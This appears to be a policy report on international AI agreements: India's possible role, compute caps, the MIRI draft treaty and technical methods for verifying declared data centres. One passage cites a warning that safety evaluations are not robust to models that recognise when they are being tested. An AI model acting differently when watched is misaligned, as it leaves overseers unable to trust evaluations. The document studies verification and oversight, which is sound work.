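Ajay Kumar's Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) argues that two countries should not make decisions whose consequences fall on everyone. It suggests that India could organise cooperation on safeguards and technical verification among countries outside the US-China rivalry. India has 1.45 billion people and much influence among developing countries, so its support would make an agreement look less like a cartel. That support would help most when Washington and Beijing asked other states to report their chips or admit inspectors. It would help much less at the start, because neither government needs Indian approval to restrain its own laboratories. India also can't commit developing countries as a bloc, because China has its own AI partners among them, including Pakistan, India's main rival.

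India has acted as a go-between before. After the Korean armistice of 1953, it chaired the commission that took charge of prisoners who refused to return home, an arrangement both the American-led and Chinese-backed sides accepted. But in 1962 India and China fought a war over their border, which they still have not settled.

In June 2020, 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese soldiers died in a clash in the Galwan valley. Agreements from 1993 and 1996 were supposed to limit forces near the disputed border and prevent the use of guns. The soldiers fought with clubs and stones, so the ban on shooting held that night, but India accused China of having massed troops in violation of the agreements. Neither agreement provided for outside inspectors to judge the accusation. India then banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. The two countries agreed on border patrols in October 2024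 and relations have improved since, but Indian officials still have good reason to want more than China's promise that it will comply with an AI agreement.

China has its own reasons to doubt India's neutrality. India belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and in February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Although India's role in BRICS shows that it keeps some distance from Washington, Beijing would probably still refuse Indian inspectors in its data centres, and Delhi would refuse Chinese ones. A neutral verifier also needs technical skill, which India's unfinished safety institute can't yet supply. India might contribute experts to a larger international team, but the hope that both sides would accept it as a third party is the weakest argument for including it.

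### India's record on arms control

India refused to join the NPT because the treaty allows nuclear weapons to states that had tested one before 1967 and forbids them to everyone else. India tested its first device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test did not violate the NPT, since India had not joined, but Canada had not intended its civilian help to be used this way. Canada's experience is a warning against exporting large numbers of AI chips based on a general promise about their use.

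In 2005 India and the United States began negotiating a compromise under which India would separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open the civilian ones to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. In return, India could buy nuclear fuel and technology despite staying outside the NPT. The IAEA approved the inspection agreement in 2008, and by 2014 India had placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under it. The Indian government chose which reactors to include, and inspectors had no access to the other eight. The same bargain for AI would leave out military data centres, where a hidden training run would be hardest to find.

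India's record on chemical weapons is better. In 1992 it joined Pakistan in renouncing them, without admitting that it had any. In 1997, as an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared about 1,000 tonnes of mustard agent. It destroyed the stockpile under international inspection and finished in 2009, before the United States and Russia. India was willing to disclose its secret stockpile and admit inspectors under a treaty that banned the weapons for every member.

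India also objected to the treaty banning nuclear tests, partly because the recognised nuclear powers accepted no timetable for disarmament. In 1996 it blocked the text in a negotiating conference that worked by consensus. Other countries took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it, but it can't enter into force without India and several others. Even so, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites every January since 1992 under an agreement not to attack them, including in years when the two countries came close to war or fought.

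This record suggests that India objects more to unequal rules than to inspections. Vaishnaw offers the nuclear industry as the model for AI because countries agreed on principles together. The former ambassador draws the opposite lesson from the same history, fearing that risk reduction between two leading powers will again lead to discriminatory controls on others. An AI limit could revive his complaint even if it applied to everyone. If the agreement banned all future training runs above 10^26 FLOP, American companies would keep the models they had already trained above that level, and India would have none. India would have a fair grievance unless the agreement gave it some access to those models or set a date for reviewing the limit.

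### The cost of a third party

Adding India would slow the negotiations, because there would be three bilateral relationships to manage instead of one, and each government would have to accept both what the others can see of its work and what it can see of theirs. India's border dispute with China would enter talks about data centres, and Pakistan might then demand a place too. If the agreement needed everyone's consent, India could also block it, as it blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in 1996. The negotiators could limit these problems by letting India discuss the whole text but vote only on duties that apply on its territory, although Indian leaders may consider such a limited role beneath their country.

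India's lack of frontier models weakens its claim to help set the limit. It also makes the limit easy for India to accept, because a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP is about 85 times the compute used for EKA-1. Accepting it will become harder as India's computing capacity grows. Officials hoped to have 100,000 GPUs in the government's pool by the end of 2026, although the pool probably had only slightly more than 50,000 in the autumn. India would find it easier to accept a common ceiling now than after a national champion had started planning to train a model above it.

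Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) consider wider use of AI a more immediate concern for India than the frontier. That priority is reasonable for a country trying to raise productivity, and it conflicts with a frontier limit less than it seems to, because translation, medical and farming services can run on models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. India would also benefit if others limited their frontier development. The lawyer Prashant Mali told The Free Press Journal that India may not be building frontier models but "can certainly become the victim of one".

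Voluntary rules are the more practical obstacle, because India could not promise other governments a complete account of its large data centres while companies were free to withhold the information. Requiring companies to report large clusters of chips would fill this gap without committing India to a broader AI law. The planned consultation is a convenient opportunity to propose this requirement.

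### Three possible roles

India could help found the agreement, join it later or open its data centres without helping to set the limit.

| Role | What India would do | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding party | Negotiate the limit and accept it from the start | The agreement looks less like a deal between two powers | Adds India's disputes with China before the first rule exists |
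| Later member | Accept the same limit after the United States and China have agreed on it | The first agreement can move faster | Resembles the NPT if India has no say in the terms |
| Host of monitored data centres | Declare large data centres and admit inspectors | Covers Indian chips and closes a refuge early | India will want something in return and may exclude military sites |

An agreement on hosting is the best place to start. It addresses the strongest reasons to involve India, which are the chips there and the country's possible use as a refuge, and it avoids making a first limit depend on trust between India and China. The nuclear bargain of 2008 offers a workable template, with India receiving chips and dependable access to AI models instead of reactor fuel. But almost a decade passed between when that bargain was first announced and when the last reactor came under inspection,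 so work on data centres should begin before a limit is ready. Private hubs should come first, because they will hold the most chips. India is also buying 3,000 GPUs for the government's own use, and the agreement should at least require it to declare how many chips are in sites that inspectors may not enter.

India should join later, on terms it has seen in draft. Washington and Beijing could consult Delhi while they negotiate, and the final text should promise any later member the same ceiling and inspections as the founders. This would address India's objection to the NPT better than a ceremonial seat would. India's interest in joining would still depend on the benefits, because a country with no frontier model gives up little by staying outside.

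Some steps need no agreement on limits. The former ambassador suggests that India seek a place in the arrangements for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful because Indian banks and companies rely on foreign models. He also wants India to press all nuclear powers to affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi did in Lima. India could make that commitment without waiting for Pakistan or China.

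Making India a founding member would become the better choice if the United States and China began with a worldwide register of AI chips instead of a limit on their own laboratories. India would then have as much to declare as many other founders, and leaving it out would leave a large and growing gap in the register.

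## Choosing a rule that can be checked

The choice of rule determines what a government must be able to see on its rival's territory. Inspectors can check a cap on training largely by counting AI chips and monitoring how operators use them. Checking a limit on research would require knowing what engineers and AI systems are working on, perhaps in a small, undeclared office. A strict rule that is hard to check may therefore restrain only the states that would have obeyed it without inspections.

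### Five candidate rules

The table compares five possible rules. Automated AI research means that AI systems design and run the experiments that lead to better AI.

| Rule | What others must observe | Secrets at risk | Value if checks are imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Whether a serious incident occurred and the state reported it | Security flaws and failed safeguards | High, because each honest warning helps |
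| Human control of nuclear weapons use | Who or what can authorise a launch | Nuclear command systems | Moderate, because each state has its own reasons to comply |
| Safety tests before release | Whether the developer tested the model, and with what results | Test methods and dangerous capabilities | Moderate, because others can retest a released model |
| Cap on training compute | How many AI chips a state has and what they are running | Data-centre locations, computing strength and workloads | Moderate for very large training runs, low for small ones |
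| Limits on automated AI research | What AI systems and researchers are working on | Code, research ideas and company plans | Low, because a small hidden project can defeat the limit |

Even incomplete incident notification is useful. If China reported four of six serious incidents, American officials would have an explanation for four events they might otherwise mistake for attacks. A state that hid an incident would avoid embarrassment but gain no lead in AI, so it has little reason to cheat.

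A bigger problem is that governments themselves may not hear about incidents. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin) reports that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. In mid-November the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

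To check that humans control nuclear weapons, inspectors would have to examine launch procedures and command software, which no nuclear power is likely to show a rival. The promise Biden and Xi made in Lima to keep humans in control has some value even without checks, but it offers little reassurance about a rival that believes automation would let it strike first.

Safety tests before release are easier to check, because outsiders can often obtain a released model and repeat the tests without entering the developer's data centre. If the model is open-weight, they only need to download it. But a rule about release doesn't cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. Tests can also miss dangers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, warns that evaluation methods are not robust to models that increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

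Governments would also need the staff and computers to repeat the tests. Lee and Hedlin report that the main American testing agency has an annual budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. China has no comparable central body, and several ministries and agencies share the supervision of AI.

A compute cap and a limit on automated research need the strongest checks, because a state that secretly broke either could gain a real lead. The compute cap is easier to check because chips are physical objects, whereas someone can copy an algorithm in seconds.

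### What states could verify, and when

Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative divided possible AI agreements into five families. They judged whether states could verify each one now, and whether they could after five years of serious effort. The table gives their results, with separate rows for two kinds of regulation.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of effort? |
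|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Combine resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Set rules for the computations they run | No | Yes |
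| Regulate weapons | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a state that shares knowledge or chips has to accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them.

Harack and colleagues wanted conclusions that would still hold after technical and political change, so they made four pessimistic assumptions. The first two are that developers can spread training across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same compute produces much more capable models. The other two are that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail.

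One study found that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some agreements would need large investments first. It also found that verifying other rules, especially detailed rules for mobile AI-enabled weapons, would face technical and political barriers. It concluded that research and policy work done now could make later verification cheaper and less threatening to national security.

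Under one proposed scheme, governments would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in each data centre. They would also build a separate data centre that both sides had verified, where they could analyse evidence without revealing the secrets in it.

On this assessment, a compute cap could not be checked if it took effect today, but it might be checkable in five years. Negotiators should therefore start building the checks before they agree on the level of the cap. The five-year estimate is a forecast, however, and it counts from when governments begin serious work. Because developers can spread training across many sites, inspectors must cover small data centres as well as large ones.

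### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed proposal for a limit. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, published it in November 2025. The proposed halt might last decades. It would restrict both compute and research, because progress in either could make up for limits on the other.

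Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training above 10^23 FLOP on an existing model. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. These runs may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission, and people may keep using existing models.

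The ban begins at about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025, and even India's EKA-1 would probably be slightly over the limit. The researchers set the limit below the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

Article V requires each country to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country must update its register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The figure of 16 follows from the training thresholds. On the draft's optimistic assumptions about chip performance, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10^24.

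Article VI requires new chips to be tracked from the factory to a declared site. Article VII requires continuous checks on how declared chips are used, and operators must switch off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot verify.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips, alternatives to machine learning, and ways to train across many small sites outside the monitored facilities. An international technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

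Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to enforce these limits at home. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

The most obvious objection is that neither government is worried enough to sign. The researchers accept this and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. They argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, stopping its use is much harder than preventing its training would have been. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) explains that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett also helped write the draft, so his paper is not independent support for it.

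Others may object that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could quickly do the safety research that people have not managed. The researchers answer that those systems might be unreliable or not capable enough. This is a good reason not to promise that a pause will be short, but it does not show that it must last decades.

Some critics might find the draft too permissive because it leaves chips in existence, so a country could quit the agreement and quickly resume training. The researchers accept this risk to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on detection and enforcement to contain it.

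The low threshold also makes the draft hard to verify. 100 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in the time that 10,000 need for 10^26. The researchers think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. A first agreement should therefore set a cap closer to 10^26 FLOP, where a violation is much harder to hide, but that cap would have to be lowered over time.

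### How a compute threshold decays

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a cap of F allows the same capability after t years as a larger amount of compute would have allowed at the start:

Equivalent compute at the start = F × g^t

With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the equivalent grows as follows.

| Years since the cap began | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency improves sixfold each year |
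|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

The number of chips that inspectors must look for shrinks at the same rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022. At a threefold annual improvement, about 1,000 would have been enough two years later.

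The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The estimate is very uncertain, because the three families gave results ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

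Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The difference is critical for a treaty that caps training compute. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's algorithms, so a cap of 10^26 leaves a tenfold margin. That margin would last about 25 months if efficiency tripled each year, 15 months if it improved sixfold, and less than seven months if it improved sixtyfold.

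To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap. After two years, a cap of 10^26 would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^25 at the threefold rate, or to 2.8 × 10^24 at the sixfold rate. At the sixfold rate, it would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 in a little over two and a half years. Starting with a high cap therefore gives inspectors only a few years to learn to find small clusters.

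Lowering the cap could also cause a political dispute. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore block a reduction that hurt its own companies. A better treaty would schedule yearly reductions in advance and require both governments' consent to cancel one. The schedule might prove too fast or too slow, but neither government could block a reduction alone.

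Developers can also gain capability without a large new training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways: letting a model compute for longer on each question, training a smaller model through distillation, and fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is less than 10^23 FLOP, so the MIRI draft would still allow it.

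Extending the rules to cover running models would not solve the problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run a highly capable model, so a rule that identifies this use by its computing pattern would become outdated too.

However, a cap on compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency gains depend on scale, so developers who keep increasing their compute benefit much more than smaller ones. If so, limiting compute would make new gains harder to find as well as harder to use. The rates in the table come from years when compute grew rapidly, so they may be too high for a world with a cap. Negotiators should not count on this slowdown, because a single unexpected discovery could still use up the margin. Barnett classes continued algorithmic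 progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments could not withdraw an algorithm once it was widely known, whereas they could raise a cap that proved too strict.

### Checking limits on research

If better algorithms undermine a compute cap, governments may want to restrict the research that produces them. In June 2026 Scher, another co-author of the MIRI draft, examined whether governments could verify such a restriction. Scher doesn't settle which research to forbid, but lists 28 possible measures: eight for uncovering secret projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for stopping the spread of dangerous models or knowledge.

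Research needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. About half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Barnett. Eight H100-equivalents is half the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters worldwide.

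Many ideas that work in small experiments on a few chips fail in larger models, though, so researchers need more computing power to find the good ones, and using it makes the researchers easier to detect. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, so governments could monitor many of them. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut the total research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even a small remaining effort could be dangerous if a government directed it.

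Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to discover secret projects. Financial rewards could encourage people to come forward. An American programme for reporting financial crimes has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 and gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected. An AI whistleblower might also need asylum for their whole family.

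Scher favours automated checks for declared companies. An AI system could examine a company's code for forbidden experiments and report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors would not have to read the rest. The company would have to prove that it had submitted all its code, and both governments would have to trust the AI system.

Inspectors could also review the methods used in every large training run on declared chips. A secret team that discovered a better algorithm would then risk exposure by using it in those runs. This would make secret research less valuable even if nobody found the team, but the team could still use a hidden data centre.

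Scher thinks hidden data centres are the hardest part of the problem and that automation makes it worse. A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, and the experts may talk or their colleagues may notice they are gone. If AI systems could do the research, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. A limit on automated research would therefore be easiest to verify before the automation succeeded. Scher is unsure how well countries could verify research restrictions, and warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

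These doubts are a reason not to centre a first agreement on a research ban. A narrower rule would be easier to check. It would require companies to declare large automated research projects and let inspectors review the training methods used on declared chips. It would miss small secret projects, but it would make their results harder to use on a large scale.

### Proposals to pace development

Several proposals in 2026 called for "pacing" AI development, which means controlling its speed without necessarily stopping it. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies argued in a signed letter that their companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous and that governments should be able to slow it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for this. They did not ask for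 an immediate slowdown or propose a limit that an inspector could check.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps for companies: admit independent evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress, and support international cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Coordination would probably require governments to confirm that rival companies could agree to slow down without breaking competition law. International cooperation would require governments to negotiate and gather evidence about foreign companies.

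The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found some support for the first of the employees' arguments. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, and the research organisation METR forecasts that AI will be able to do more than 99 per cent of the tasks by 2032. But as of August 2026, Epoch AI's tests had shown no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. IFP considers the dangers plausible but hard to measure, and supports preparation that would be worthwhile even if the dangers proved small.

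IFP would make the pacing of AI development conditional on a risk threshold. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. AI progress could still be faster than it is today. This proposal is more precise than a general call to slow down, but IFP leaves the thresholds for others to set, and measuring them would require access to companies' internal work.

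IFP makes 23 recommendations, most of them to the American government. Those most relevant to an agreement with China are:

- Congress should give the federal testing centre at least $84 million a year, more than five times the budget that Lee and Hedlin report.
- The centre and industry should form a consortium to develop verification tools, test them on real hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre.
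- Intelligence agencies should develop ways to monitor foreign AI computing without the other country's help.
- American officials should use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures.

IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and give the United States more time to manage the risks. Beijing would probably see this as further evidence that pacing is a plan to hold China back. Joint work on verification could ease that suspicion if Chinese engineers helped design the tools from the start. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could make more cooperation possible between the two countries on cross-border risks. A verifiable data centre would be a practical first project, because both governments could test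 it before either accepted a limit.

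## Checking declared data centres

A verifiable data centre would let one government confirm what another government's chips are doing without obtaining the models on them. The host is the state where the data centre stands, and the verifier is the rival government or a third party that both accept. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four questions. At a declared site, the verifier checks whether the host did the work it reported, whether that work obeyed the rule, and whether the chips did anything else. The fourth question is whether the host has chips it never reported, which requires other methods.

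### One verification cycle

Suppose a host declares a site with 20,000 AI chips, and the two governments check it every 90 days. The host first reports how many chips are there and who owns them. It also prepares a record of each large job, including the code, the data, the resulting model and the checkpoints (snapshots of the model saved during training). These records contain nearly everything a rival would want to steal, so they stay on the host's computers.

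The verifier receives a cryptographic commitment to the host's records instead of the records themselves. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the file or find a second file with the same string. Once the host has handed over the hashes, it can't change its records undetected, because the new versions wouldn't match. However, a hash doesn't show that a record was true, so the verifier also needs evidence that the host didn't write.

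Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, could help a verifier check a host's reports about its data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, while the host kept the traffic itself. The host's reports would then have to be consistent with the traffic that the taps had already hashed.

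At the end of the period, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the host to produce the matching data. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, its chance of picking at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges would detect misreporting in 0.1 per cent of the records with 96 per cent confidence. The number of challenges needed doesn't grow with the number of records the site produces. If a serious breach had to affect 1.6 per cent of the records, about 200 challenges would give the same confidence. Both figures assume that the verifier can recognise a false record when it picks one.

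To check the declared work, the verifier re-runs a sample of it on a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both governments have secured. For training, it starts from one checkpoint, repeats the work up to the next and compares the result with the host's record. For inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, it gives the declared model the same requests and compares the answers. It then adds up the confirmed work and compares the total with what 20,000 chips could have done in 90 days.

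*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper MIRI published in June, sets out what happens when a check goes wrong. If the host can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match its hash, the host has failed the check. If a re-run gives a different answer, the host may have lied or a component may have broken, so the parties investigate. Cankaya wants both governments to learn in advance what ordinary faults look like. Without that knowledge, a verifier could soon wreck the agreement by treating every fault as cheating, or a host could get away with cheating by blaming it on faults.

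### What a re-run can prove

Running the same job twice may give slightly different results, even if nobody cheats. AI chips perform many calculations at once and round each result, so changing the order of the calculations can change the last digits. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore requires recorded files to match their hashes exactly, but allows recomputed numbers to differ within a small tolerance. The verifier can check each block of work separately, so using more machines can speed up the check.

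Removing the variation would be better, because any tolerance leaves some room for false results. Cankaya cites a system called Verde, which controls the order of the arithmetic and has produced identical language-model outputs on several Nvidia chips. This is encouraging for inference, but training a frontier model involves thousands of chips exchanging results for months.

Even a perfect match shows only that the recorded steps lead to the recorded result. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier must also rule out a record that the host constructed without doing the work. They suggest having the host train on its data in a random order that it doesn't control. They also suggest that the verifier check whether each checkpoint shows the usual signs of having just learned the latest data, and whether the model improved with compute at a normal rate.

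Researchers have tested some of these methods, but only in a few experiments, and it is unclear which combination would be enough. Random ordering also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A re-run is therefore strong evidence about ordinary inference but weaker evidence about how a host trained its newest models.

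### The compute account

Re-running samples tests the work that the host reported. To find out whether the chips also did something else, the verifier needs a compute account, which compares the site's capacity with its declared work. If the site's chips have a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and average 40 per cent of it, known as 40 per cent utilisation, their output over 90 days is:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

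Suppose the agreement forbids any undeclared job above 10^24 FLOP, the training limit in the MIRI draft. That is about 1.6 per cent of the site's output, so errors in the account have to stay below that.

The simplest of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe is to count chip-hours. The verifier converts the declared work into the time it should have taken:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations / (top speed per hour × utilisation)

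The site has 43.2 million chip-hours in the 90 days. An invented account might look like this.

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Operations at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 31.2 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Declared inference | 11.1 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Unexplained | 0.9 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Total | 43.2 | 6.2 × 10^25 |

The verifier has explained 98 per cent of the chips' time, but the other 2 per cent is still enough for a forbidden job.

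Real accounts would also contain errors in the utilisation figure, which can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent depending on the job, the chips and the software. If the verifier assumed 40 per cent and the host's engineers had reached 45 per cent, the difference would be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost eight times the limit. The verifier could protect itself by assuming the host is very efficient, but then an honest host with slow software couldn't account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a host reach the assumed efficiency. That would reduce false alarms, but it would also give a rival some technical help.

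The verifier can make a second estimate from power meters by multiplying the energy used by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy. This efficiency varies with the type of calculation, the temperature and other factors. When Meta trained Llama 3, the work rate varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, which is about the size of the whole margin in this example. Training software also often repeats calculations because storing and fetching the earlier results would be slower, so the chips may perform more operations than the model requires.

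A third method compares power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. This would help catch mistakes in the other two estimates, but the verifier would need either a reliable model of each job's power use or similar chips to run the job on.

The size of the cap matters more than the choice of method, and compute accounting can support a high cap much sooner than a low one. The same site could exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP within 90 days only if it did nothing else and averaged more than 64 per cent utilisation. Over a full year at 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, so the verifier could leave up to 40 per cent of them unexplained and still rule out a breach of the cap. Unexplained operations at different sites add up, though, and with ten such sites the margin would fall to 4 per cent. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave a margin of 0.04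 per cent for the same ten sites, far smaller than the errors described above.

Some sites could avoid much of this accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting how quickly data can pass between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas a model answering questions mostly sends out text. An operator could wire chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and a slow link to the outside. The groups could still serve users, but training a large model across them would be very inefficient. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. This would suit a site the host had declared for inference only, but not one where the agreement allowed some training.

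### Checking without seeing the model

A trusted cluster can protect the host's secrets if the two governments control different parts of it. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can rely on the results. The host controls the surrounding room, including the people and cables that leave it. The host can then let models and data into the cluster, knowing that only a short verdict will come out.

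Verdicts release information far too slowly for anyone to copy a model through them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If each check released a single yes-or-no answer and the verifier ran 10,000 checks a day, copying the model would take more than four million years. A more realistic danger is that one well-chosen question could reveal a valuable research method. The host should therefore be able to restrict what kinds of questions the tests may include, even if it doesn't see every question.

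Fixed software, human examiners or AI agents could run the tests. Fixed software reveals the fewest secrets, but its designers have to anticipate every kind of computing job. Human examiners can follow up a suspicious result, but they remember what they learn. AI agents could also adapt their questions, and the governments could wipe the agents' memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues consider AI agents promising, though they don't know when the agents will be reliable enough.

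Each side may still suspect that the other has tampered with the cluster's chips. Cankaya notes that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His design avoids the problem by having each government bring its own computers to an isolated room at the host's site. Both sets of computers receive the same data and repeat the job, and nothing leaves the room unless their results match.

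The host also has to know that the verifier's equipment sends out only the agreed result. Cankaya proposes an optical splitter, essentially fused strands of glass fibre, which gives the host an identical copy of each signal. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it with a microscope. The host then converts the signal and sends it on at a time it chooses, so the verifier's equipment can't hide information in the timing. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the host forwarded the signal correctly. A deliberate fault could still leak one bit of information, so the parties would agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

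I find no fault with the principle, but the system would still need complex software to reassemble and re-run the host's jobs.

Another approach uses confidential computing, a chip feature that isolates data and lets only an approved program process it. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried using it to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools. *Trusting What You Cannot See* also re-runs work in a protected area of this kind. The approach is practical for partners who trust the chip's manufacturer, but China and the United States may not.

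Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of protected hardware. As *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains, the host writes the computation as a set of equations, then proves that it knows values for all the intermediate steps that satisfy every equation, without revealing those values. The hidden values can include the model's weights, so the host can prove that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the model secret.

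Many of these proofs use the sumcheck protocol. To check a sum of 2^n terms, the verifier sends the host a random challenge in each of n short rounds, and a cheating host will almost certainly fail one of them. A sum of about a billion terms, or 2^30, takes only 30 rounds. The host does much more work than the verifier, because it must process every remaining term in each round. That number halves each round, so the host processes about two billion terms in total, and a large AI model involves many such sums.

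*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explores proofs that require less computation, including proofs that a model in use is the one that passed certification. Such proofs would be valuable for enforcing a rule that requires safety tests before release. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs, if they become practical, as an alternative to re-running work. They still wouldn't show that the host ran nothing else, so the verifier would also need the compute account.

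### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers, three relying mainly on equipment and three on people. A full version of any one layer could in principle be enough to answer all four of the verifier's questions, so each can serve as a backup if another fails.

| Layer | What it observes | Whom the verifier must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data a chip processes | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Early versions exist but are probably not secure enough |
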